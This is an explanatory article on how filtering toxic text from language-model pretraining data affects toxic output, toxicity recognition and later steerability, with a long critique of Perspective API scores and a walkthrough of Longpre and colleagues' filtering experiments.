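# Filtering Toxic Text from Pretraining Data: Effects on Toxicity Detection and Later Steerability

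## What is toxicity filtering, and which abilities of a model can it change?

Toxicity filtering is the removal of abusive, hateful or obscene text from a language model's training data. Most of that data comes from the public web, which contains a good deal of abuse. Models tend to reproduce the sorts of text they are trained on, so developers remove some of the abuse before training. A model trained on few slurs may write fewer of them, but it may also be worse at recognizing them, and some researchers suspect that it is harder to correct later.

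The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a large test of toxic output, adopted that wording. The definition covers hate speech, meaning abuse of people for their ethnicity, religion, sex and the like, as well as swearing at a stranger. Most experiments, however, count a text as toxic if it scores high on an automatic classifier. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), who pretrained 28 models on differently curated data for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, warn that they use "toxic" for documents that trigger the classifier, whether or not a human reader would find them toxic.

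### From web pages to a chatbot

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model. The developer collects a large body of text, called the corpus, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A neural network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers after each batch of predictions. At this stage, the model gets no separate instruction about what is true or polite. It learns whatever helps it predict the next token, which in a forum thread full of slurs is sometimes a slur.

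Pretraining produces a base model, which simply continues the text it is given. It will write a recipe from the opening lines of one, and it is likely to continue a racist rant in the same way.

Later steps, called post-training, shape this raw behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions with good answers. The model learns to imitate those answers and begins to act like an assistant. In direct preference optimisation, the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt and marks the better one in each pair. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

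Most people only use models that have been through post-training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the premise that filtering the pretraining corpus should be judged by how the model behaves after post-training.

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is one of two corpora that come up often in this research. Colin Raffel and colleagues made it from Common Crawl, a project that scrapes a large part of the web every month. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how they did it. They took the April 2019 snapshot and dropped lines that had fewer than three words or lacked closing punctuation. They also dropped documents with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector did not classify as English with at least 99% probability, and every document containing a word from a list of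 obscenities. These rules cut the English part of the snapshot from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion, and removing toxic text was a small part of that cleaning.

The other corpus, the Pile, is about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including books, research papers, code, court documents and web pages. Its compilers also did a kind of filtering by hand when they chose the sources, leaving out some they considered too toxic or explicit.

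According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), developers usually filter a pretraining corpus by removing low-quality pages first, then duplicates, then toxic text.

### Address lists, word lists and classifiers

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, sort most toxicity filters into three types. The crudest type filters by web address. The developer takes a list of unwanted sites, most of them pornographic, and drops every page from them. This takes little computation because no program has to read the text. It works fairly well against pornography, but it misses abuse on ordinary forums or in comments under news articles.

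A word list filters documents by the words in their text. For C4, Raffel's team used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words" and removed every document that contained even one listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that C4 would have 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the word list, compared with 365 million and 156 billion with it. The list therefore removed about one document in thirteen but a fifth of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. Word lists also ignore context. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many instances of the word "bitch", all of which referred to dogs or other animals.

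A classifier is a trained model that scores the text as a whole. Jigsaw trained the one behind Perspective on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, which people had labelled for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Arnett and colleagues built a classifier for old books and newspapers that grades text from 0 to 3 in each of five categories, such as religious bias and violence. Classifiers handle context better than word lists do, but they also make mistakes, such as flagging a harmless mention of a minority group.

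### What a threshold does

The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it, so a lower threshold removes more text. Jigsaw suggests thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. Longpre and colleagues tried five thresholds on both corpora and measured how much text remained. They used a copy of C4 that had not been filtered with the original word list.

| Filter | C4 kept | The Pile kept |
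|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 80.7% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 60.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | 70.7% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removes about 2.5% of C4, the text that the classifier is almost certain is toxic. At 0.3, it removes nearly 40%, and much of that text may not be toxic. Gehman and colleagues argue that, because of how Jigsaw calibrates the score, it can be read as the probability that a text is toxic. On that reading, a page that scores between 0.3 and 0.5 is more likely harmless than toxic, and 15% of C4 falls in that range. This interpretation is only approximate for web pages, since Jigsaw built the score on reader comments, but it gives a rough idea of how much harmless text a strict filter may remove.

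Longpre and colleagues also ran a writing-quality classifier over both corpora, and documents with high toxicity scores were rated higher in quality than documents with low ones. Books partly explain this, because they are well edited but also contain swearing and sex. A toxicity filter therefore removes some good prose along with the abuse, so any experiment that uses one changes more than the amount of abuse in the training data.

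The same score can also be used for an inverse toxicity filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents and so raises the share of toxic text in the rest. Longpre and colleagues tried this on C4, removing every document with a score below 0.06 and keeping 92.2% of the data.

### Three things that a filter may change

Developers filter mainly to reduce toxic generation, in which the model itself produces toxic text. For example, an airline's chatbot might insult a passenger who loses his temper while complaining about a lost suitcase. A model can also produce abusive text after a harmless prompt.

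Toxicity recognition is the ability to tell whether a text is toxic or hateful. Some papers call it toxicity identification or detection. It matters most for content moderation, where a platform uses a model to sort through what its users write. A moderation tool might catch every swearword but miss a post about an ethnic group "bred to be good at sports and entertainment", because the phrase contains no slur and could be mistaken for a compliment. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) uses the sentence containing this phrase as an example of the subtle hate that detectors miss.

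Steerability is how far a developer can change a model's behaviour after pretraining, and how much its other abilities get worse as a result. Suppose a company downloads a base model to build a homework helper. It fine-tunes the model on polite dialogues and adds an instruction to be respectful, but the helper still gives nasty replies when a pupil pastes in a toxic message. When the company steers the model more strongly, the nasty replies stop, but its explanations of fractions become vague and clumsy.

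Researchers measure this by comparing the toxicity of one base model before and after some treatment. Li and colleagues tried a polite instruction, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and inference-time intervention, which shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it generates text. They also track cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. If the loss rises after detoxification, the treatment has damaged the model's general ability.

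These abilities don't necessarily change together. A base model could generate a lot of toxic text but be easy to steer away from it, or generate little but be hard to steer away from the toxicity that remains. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering reduced toxic generation but also made models worse at recognizing toxicity. Evaluating filtering only by toxic generation therefore leaves out its effects on recognition and steerability, which a developer may also care about.

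### The four tests

Gehman and colleagues built the RealToxicityPrompts data set to test how a model finishes sentences. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawn evenly from four bands of Perspective scores, and cut each sentence in half. The model writes 25 continuations of each first half, and Perspective scores them for toxicity. The test measures toxic generation, and repeating it after a detoxifying treatment measures steerability.

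Gehman and colleagues report how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scores 0.5 or more for toxicity. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, this happened with 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. A model with a 1-in-40 chance of producing such a continuation on each try, whatever the prompt, would reach 47% on this measure, so the 48% figure does not mean that GPT-2 was abusive half the time.

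The other three data sets test recognition. They consist of labeled texts, and the model has to say whether each one is hateful or offensive. Longpre and colleagues fine-tune each pretrained model on part of the data set and then test it on the rest. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. Because every model gets the same fine-tuning, any consistent gap between models must come from pretraining, but the score does not measure how well the base model would do without fine-tuning.

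ToxiGen, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign. GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, wrote them all by imitating examples that the researchers had collected. Some 98.2% contain no slur or profanity, so a model cannot do well just by looking for rude words. Each label comes from the kind of example GPT-3 was imitating, but human judges who checked a sample agreed that 94.5% of the toxic statements were hate speech. Li and colleagues use ToxiGen to test detection, and they also give its statements to a model as prompts and score the toxicity of what the model writes next. A high "ToxiGen score" is therefore good when it measures detection and bad when it measures generation.

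*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) focuses on what a remark implies. Its dataset has 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Crowd workers recorded whether each post was offensive, whether the writer meant to offend, which group the post was about and what stereotype it suggested. The standard example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which most listeners will take to mean that the women are less qualified. Longpre and colleagues use only the labels for whether a post is offensive.

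*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) introduced the DynaHate dataset. Trained annotators wrote entries to trick a hate-speech classifier, the researchers retrained the classifier on those entries, and the annotators then tried to trick the new version. After four rounds the dataset had 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. In the later rounds, half the entries are small edits of another entry that flip its label, for example by changing the target of an attack from black people to the local council. A classifier that relies on angry tone will mislabel one entry in each pair. Longpre and colleagues test on the third and fourth rounds, for which the annotators searched real hate sites for material.

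## How far can automatic toxicity scores be trusted?

Most figures for toxic generation are counts of texts that Perspective scored above some cutoff, and in several of the main experiments researchers also used Perspective to choose which documents to remove. Its scores agree fairly well with human judgment. They can show that one model is far more abusive than another, if the researchers scored both at about the same time. They are much less useful for measuring small differences between models, scoring long documents, or comparing results from different years.

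### How Jigsaw built Perspective

Perspective grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. As part of that work, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (*Ex Machina*, 2016) studied personal attacks in comments on English Wikipedia. They trained a classifier on more than 100,000 comments labelled by crowd workers and ran it over 63 million comments. Its ratings were as good as the pooled ratings of three crowd workers.

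Jigsaw opened Perspective API in 2017. Raters marked online comments as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or not sure, and the classifier learned to predict their answers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, found that the raters' instructions did not match Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions let raters apply the label on either ground alone. A merely blunt comment could therefore be labeled toxic even if nobody would have left over it. Jigsaw did not document who the raters were, so outsiders cannot tell whose sense of rudeness the classifier learned.

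The classifier scores only the text, with no information about who is speaking to whom, so an insult traded between friends gets the same score as one sent to a stranger. Its scores also depend on wording in odd ways. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which sentences with the same meaning but a different word order got different scores, and in which well-known antisemitic code words lowered a message's score.

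*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a newer model that Jigsaw developed for the service, a single multilingual model that reads text character by character instead of in word fragments. Lees and colleagues tested it on disguised spellings, hateful emoji and comments that mix languages, all of which can mislead a classifier that looks for familiar words.

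### What a score of 0.7 means

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher toxicity score only means the classifier is more certain that the text is toxic. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore not necessarily more abusive than one that scores 0.5. Ordinary swearing may score higher than a carefully worded call to drive out a minority because the swearing is easier to recognise.

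Some researchers, including Gehman and colleagues, treat the toxicity score as a calibrated probability. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that. Jigsaw normalises the scores on a data set in which half the texts are toxic, a much higher share than on the web. In GPT-2's training corpus, for example, Gehman and colleagues found that only 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more.

Suppose that the score were a perfect probability on Jigsaw's even mix of toxic and harmless texts. A score of 0.9 would then be nine times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. If 5% of the documents in a web corpus are toxic, there are 19 harmless documents for each toxic one, so only about 9 of every 28 documents that score 0.9 would be toxic. Even at 0.95, only half would be toxic. Real pages won't follow this calculation exactly, and nobody knows the true share of toxic pages, but the scores would overstate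 the chance of toxicity in any corpus where toxic text is rare. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 may therefore remove much more harmless text than you would expect from the threshold.

### Scoring whole documents

Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments, while a pretraining corpus consists of web pages, articles and books. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service scored only the first 501 characters (about 80 words) of each text, a limit that Jigsaw does not document. The average C4 document is three or four times as long, at around 430 tokens.

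A developer who sends in a whole page therefore gets a score only for its opening. The alternative is to cut the page into passages, score each one, and combine the scores. Using the highest score penalises long documents. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless passage in a hundred, a harmless page of four passages has a 4% chance of removal, and a harmless book of 400 passages has a 98% chance. Using the average can miss one vicious paragraph in a long, otherwise mild article.

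Longpre and colleagues found that documents scored as highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average document in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. They also scored about five times as high for profanity and more than four times as high for sexual content. Books account for some of this, since they had the longest documents and the highest toxicity scores of all the Pile's sources.

Such documents also rate higher for quality partly because of how the quality classifier works. Longpre and colleagues took it from Google's PaLM and GLaM models, and the PaLM team had used books, along with Wikipedia and a few selected websites, as examples of good text, so it tends to score books highly. Still, the conflict between the two scores points to a real problem with using Perspective here. Perspective was trained on comments, so it may mistake a murder scene in a novel for a threat, even though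 the scene is unlikely to drive anyone out of a discussion.

Document length also helps explain why two teams lost such different amounts of C4. Welbl and colleagues removed every document that scored above 0.2 and lost 15% of the documents. Longpre and colleagues used a looser threshold of 0.3 but lost 39%, partly because their copy of C4 still contained the pages that the original word list would have removed. Their percentages also seem to count text, not documents. They report that the word list alone removes 21% of C4, which matches the fifth of its tokens that Dodge and colleagues counted, not the one document in thirteen that the list removes. If the documents above 0.3 are 2.5 times as long as the average, then 39% of the text is only about 16% of the documents. This estimate is rough because the 2.5 figure may rest on a different cutoff, but it means that the share a filter removes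 can look more than twice as large when measured in text instead of documents.

### The same service as filter and judge

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective scores both to choose which documents to remove from the pretraining data and to decide which of the model's continuations counted as toxic. The prompts from RealToxicityPrompts were also selected using Perspective. Welbl and colleagues say they filtered their training data with Perspective because it most closely matches the target of the automatic evaluation. When they filtered a model's output, they trained a separate classifier to avoid using Perspective for both filtering and evaluation.

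When Perspective is used both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate its output, two kinds of error go unnoticed. A forum post that implies, without a rude word, that women cannot do mathematics might get a low score and stay in the corpus. The model then learns to write similar posts, which also get low scores, so the test counts them as harmless. Conversely, if Perspective gives a high toxicity score to a page on which a gay man describes his wedding, the filter removes it, the model writes less about gay weddings, and its toxicity score improves. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such errors become invisible in both filtering and evaluation. They counted 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

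The results are still informative even though Perspective both filters the training data and scores the output. A model trained on filtered text could still write plenty of high-scoring text, especially after a toxic prompt, so a drop in its score shows that the model has changed. But the drop doesn't show whether people would find the output less toxic. The recognition tests mostly avoid this problem because people labeled Social Bias Frames and DynaHate. When a filtered model does worse on them, Perspective's scores have affected only its training data, not its grading.

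### What human raters made of the flagged text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. They made several detoxified versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4 by filtering its training data, filtering its output, steering it away from toxic text during generation, or combining these methods. For each version, they collected 300 continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. At least three raters from a pool of 49 contractors judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt.

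A random sample from a detoxified model would have contained very few high-scoring texts, so the researchers included more of them and corrected for this when calculating averages. They dropped the "not sure" answers, about 1% of the total, and counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

The versions with lower Perspective scores generally also got lower human ratings, and the order of the methods was largely the same, so people could notice the effect of detoxification. But the raters did not agree especially well with one another, which limits how closely any classifier can match their judgments. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.48.

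Perspective was least reliable on the texts it scored highest. After strong detoxification, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were not toxic according to human raters. The gap between Perspective's scores and human ratings widened as detoxification got stronger or combined several methods. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Earlier studies had found that Perspective also overrates the toxicity of African-American English, reclaimed slurs and plain statements such as "I am a gay man".

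We would expect this pattern when real toxicity becomes rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 80 of them and 18 harmless ones, so most flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only five toxic continuations, it flags four of those and about 20 harmless ones. The classifier's error rates haven't changed, but five out of six flags are now wrong. A further fall in the score could come entirely from the model avoiding harmless words that set off the classifier.

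A smaller test by the same team used tweets as prompts, some in African-American English and some in the English more typical of white Americans. For the heavily filtered model, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters, who judged 100 samples for each dialect, found no clear difference, with average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. Their ratings did confirm that filtering reduced toxicity, since they had given the unfiltered model scores of 0.11 and 0.10.

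This evidence is limited because the raters read short machine-written continuations and the study covers one modest-sized model from 2021. It is still the best direct check on the circular design, and it gives much more reason to trust large drops in Perspective scores than small ones. A fall from 40% to 20% in the share of flagged texts probably reflects a difference readers would notice, but a fall from 2% to 1% may not.

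### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often for good reasons, such as new slurs and changes in the meaning of old ones. It did not provide numbered versions that researchers could go back to, and it warned users that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of these updates by rescoring old texts with Perspective.

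Gehman and colleagues had scored RealToxicityPrompts with the Perspective API by September 2020. When the same texts were rescored in February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way. Scores for the full sentences had shifted even more, with the number between 0.75 and 1 falling from 25,000 to 5,228. Because the texts were identical, the whole change came from the API.

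This also affected published comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, ranks language models on many tests, including toxicity. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old and covered 37 models, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored outputs. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd (first is the least toxic) as the measured share of toxic continuations in the same outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Most other changes were small, and the least toxic models barely moved.

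Scores for detoxification methods also changed with the version of the service. For one method from late 2022, the published average toxicity of the worst continuation per prompt was 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% on rescoring. The published comparison used older methods' scores copied from an earlier paper, so part of the method's reported advantage over them came from the newer version of the service. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, the method compared less well with the others.

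The main lesson for filtering experiments is to compare models within a study, not across studies. If Longpre and colleagues scored all their models in the same period, drift can't explain the difference between a filtered and an unfiltered one. But toxicity rates from a 2020 paper and a 2023 paper are not on the same scale, and neither are their thresholds. A cutoff of 0.5 would have removed much less text in 2023 than in 2020.

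### How often filters agree

Different filters would remove roughly the same text if toxicity were easy to define. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using English sentences from Common Crawl that mention a person's gender or place of origin. It compared four filters: the word list used to filter C4, the HateBase list of slurs, the classifier released with the open corpus Dolma, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The comparison did not include Perspective, but Dolma's classifier was trained on comments released by Jigsaw.

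At least one of the four filters flagged 72,659 sentences. If the filters had agreed perfectly, each would have flagged all of them. Of the flagged sentences that mention Central Americans, the C4 word list flagged 99.3%, Dolma's classifier 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. Of those that mention transgender people, the word list flagged 76.8% and HateBase 3.5%. Two developers could therefore both report filtering out toxic text but have removed almost entirely different sentences.

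Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, including one flagged by Dolma's classifier that explained how to examine a wart. The figure would probably be lower for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The panel was also very small, and the students judged whether a sentence was worth keeping rather than whether it was toxic.

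The audit scored single sentences, but developers usually filter whole documents, and disagreement might be smaller for a page full of abuse. Even so, an experiment that uses one filter tests the effect of removing what that filter flags, so a result obtained with Perspective might not hold for a developer who uses a word list.

### What happens when Perspective closes

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and that it wants to work on new challenges. It will not help users move to another service.

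Hartmann and colleagues argue that the closure makes the drift problem permanent. Until now, a researcher who doubted an old result could rescore the texts, as Pozzobon and colleagues did. After December, nobody will be able to check a published score, put a new model on the same scale as an old one, or repeat a Perspective filter on a fresh copy of the web. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 data sets, so others can compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. But these scores don't cover new text, including the output of future models.

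They have also asked Jigsaw to release the old model versions and the raters' guidelines, which would solve much of the problem. They admit that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its commercial competitors did about their own tools. The obvious alternatives to Perspective differ in who controls them and who decides what counts as toxic.

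| Tool | Can a researcher keep the same version? | Who defines toxicity? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | Yes | Jigsaw, through the comments it released for training | Scores swearing as toxic whatever the intent; covers 7 languages, against Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | No, the model behind its "latest" label may change | OpenAI, with 13 fixed categories | Users depend on one company again |
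| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open safety models | Yes, but the prompt must stay the same too | Whoever writes the prompt | A change in the prompt can change the results |

Detoxify is the closest substitute for Perspective, so it shares many of the same tendencies. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible because the user can define toxicity in the prompt, but developers built them to catch unsafe content in general, which is a broader category. On the sentences that none of the four filters flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy rather than rudeness.

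Such models don't agree closely with one another either. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two safety models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, reached 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Switching from one model to another could change a study's results as much as some of the Perspective updates did.

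Researchers can also ask a general-purpose chatbot to judge toxicity. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, report that chatbots judge unfamiliar kinds of text well, but their confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy, and their judgments of what is offensive may not fit the local culture. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers use human labels where possible, and otherwise use an open classifier and record its exact version. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and reading abuse all day is unpleasant. But a few hundred ratings per model were enough for Welbl and colleagues to find errors that automatic scores on 100,000 prompts had not revealed.

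## What happened when the same model was trained on filtered and unfiltered text?

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the toxicity filter. No fuller public test seems to have appeared since. The filtered models wrote much less toxic text than the unfiltered ones but were slightly worse at recognizing it. Only the strictest filter caused a large loss of recognition, and only on one of the two corpora.

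### How Longpre's team set up the comparison

The team removed near-duplicate documents from C4 and the Pile, then made six filtered versions of each corpus, one for each of the five Perspective thresholds and one for the word list. They also made a version of C4 with the inverse filter. They pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on each filtered version and on each of the two unfiltered corpora.

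Every model trained for 88,064 steps, with 4,096 passages of 512 tokens per step, for a total of about 185 billion tokens regardless of how much text the filter had removed. A model with a smaller corpus therefore trained on some of its text more than once. Dodge and colleagues counted 198 billion tokens in C4 without the word list, so the unfiltered model would have gone through its corpus about once. The strictest filter left roughly 120 billion tokens, enough for about two thirds of the training run. These are estimates, and the real corpora were somewhat smaller because the team had removed near-duplicates.

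The team tested the base models for toxic generation without fine-tuning them. On RealToxicityPrompts, it used the same measure as Gehman and colleagues, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. It also used prompts mentioning people by gender, race or religion, which Google had developed for its PaLM model. For these, each model generated 50 continuations, and the result is the average share that scored 0.5 or more.

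Fine-tuning for each recognition test lasted 10,000 steps of 128 examples, about 30 passes through a data set the size of Social Bias Frames or DynaHate, so the models had plenty of opportunity to learn the task.

### How far toxic output fell

The table gives the results for C4. The last column averages the relative changes from the unfiltered model in the other three columns.

| Filter on C4 | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Identity prompts | Average change |
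|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 41.8% | 3.9% | |
| Threshold 0.95 | 84.3% | 41.9% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 81.1% | 40.3% | 3.1% | −9.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 71.3% | 34.8% | 2.4% | −23.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 65.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 55.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 74.7% | 31.8% | 2.3% | −25.6% |
| Inverse filter | 87.8% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +15.6% |

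The mildest filter, which removed the 2.3% of C4 with toxicity scores above 0.95, produced a model just as toxic as the one trained on unfiltered text, presumably because plenty of abusive text scores lower than that. At thresholds of 0.9 and below, each stricter filter reduced toxic output.

Even after filtering at 0.3, which removed 39% of the corpus, the model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 55% of the toxic prompts, down from 84.6% without filtering. This measure counts a prompt as failed if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, filtering would have cut the chance per continuation from 7.2% to 3.1%, a drop of more than half, while the share of failed prompts fell by only about a third. The true chances will differ because some prompts are more provoking than others, but the measure understates the improvement when most prompts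 fail.

The identity prompts, which test whether a model becomes abusive when a group is merely mentioned, show the largest relative fall, from 3.9% to 1.2%. But Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences about minorities, so some of the fall may come from the filtered model writing fewer such sentences.

### Where the loss of recognition comes from

The recognition scores, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, moved much less.

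| Filter on C4 | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | |
| Threshold 0.95 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% |
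| Word list | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8% |
| Inverse filter | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% |

The 5.2% loss at a threshold of 0.3 averages four relative losses that varied widely. Scores fell from 91.2 to 89.4 (2.0%) on Social Bias Frames, from 91.1 to 90.2 (1.0%) on ToxiGen, from 89.0 to 82.1 (7.8%) on DynaHate's third round, and from 84.2 to 75.6 (10.2%) on its fourth. The two DynaHate rounds account for about 86% of the combined loss, so most of it comes from texts that annotators wrote specifically to fool a classifier.

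ToxiGen scores hardly changed under any filter, although a model trained on filtered text might be expected to miss hate that contains no slurs. The reason may be that GPT-3 generated all the statements, so they probably resemble one another and a model can learn most of what it needs during fine-tuning. If that is right, ToxiGen is a poor test of how such a model would handle the subtle hate that people write, and DynaHate is more informative.

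The 5.2% fall in recognition score can't be compared directly with the 52.1% fall in toxic generation, because a recognition score of 50 is already no better than chance. Counting mistakes is more useful. Given pairs of one toxic and one harmless text, the unfiltered C4 model put about 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order, averaged over the four tests. Filtering at a threshold of 0.3 raised this to about 16. On DynaHate's fourth round, the hardest test, mistakes rose from 16 to 24, so a moderation team relying on the filtered model would have roughly 50% more of them to deal with. At a threshold of 0.7, which already cut toxic output by almost a quarter, the average was between 12 and 13.

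### The Pile and the word list

On the Pile, filtering had the same two effects, but both were weaker. The share of toxic continuations also fell on the identity prompts, from 4.6% without a filter to 2.2% at a threshold of 0.3.

| Filter on the Pile | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Toxic generation | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 44.4% | | |
| Threshold 0.95 | 85.6% | 43.9% | −1.9% | −0.5% |
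| Threshold 0.9 | 80.4% | 41.9% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 83.3% | 39.9% | −18.1% | −1.0% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 83.3% | 35.0% | −26.7% | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 78.5% | 31.4% | −31.1% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 76.1% | 33.6% | −28.0% | −1.6% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the filter kept 60% of the Pile and 61% of C4, but toxic generation fell by 31% with the Pile and 52% with C4. Document length may contribute to the difference. Longpre and colleagues found that the average document in the Pile is 2.4 times as long as in C4. If Perspective scores only the opening of a long text, as Hartmann and colleagues report, the filter would have missed more of the Pile's toxic text.

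Results on the Pile also cast doubt on the sharp drop in recognition on C4 between thresholds 0.5 and 0.3. At the strictest threshold, scores on DynaHate's fourth round fell 8.6 points on C4 but only 2.8 on the Pile, from 84.1 to 81.3. The drop on C4 might be a real effect of that corpus, or one training run may have turned out badly. Without that run, filtering lowers recognition by between 0.5% and 2.7% everywhere in the study.

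The word list did surprisingly well for a crude tool. On C4, it removed 21% of the text and a Perspective filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed 24%, and both reduced toxicity recognition by 1.8%. The Perspective filter reduced toxic output by 35% and the word list by 26%, but Perspective also scored the output for toxicity, which gives its own filter an advantage. On the Pile, the model trained with the word list failed on fewer toxic prompts than any model trained with a Perspective filter.

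### Removing the least toxic text instead

The model trained with the inverse filter was the most toxic in the table, and it also scored highest on all four tests of recognizing toxicity. Longpre and colleagues concluded that anyone building a model to detect toxicity should use an inverse filter.

That advice may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The inverse filter removed the cleanest 7.8% of C4, which raised the share of text scoring above 0.5 only from 24.2% to 26.2%. Two extra percentage points of toxic text seem unlikely to have improved results on every recognition test on their own. The same model also answered ordinary questions better, by 1.7% on average, and toxic text seems an unlikely cause of that. Perhaps the model improved because many of the removed documents were poor training material, such as lists and boilerplate with little connected prose.

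The team also suggested that developers use pretraining to teach models to recognize toxic text, then reduce toxic generation with methods such as instruction tuning. It did not test the second step on its filtered and unfiltered models. Li and colleagues later tested that step after adding toxic text directly to the corpus.

### The cost to question answering

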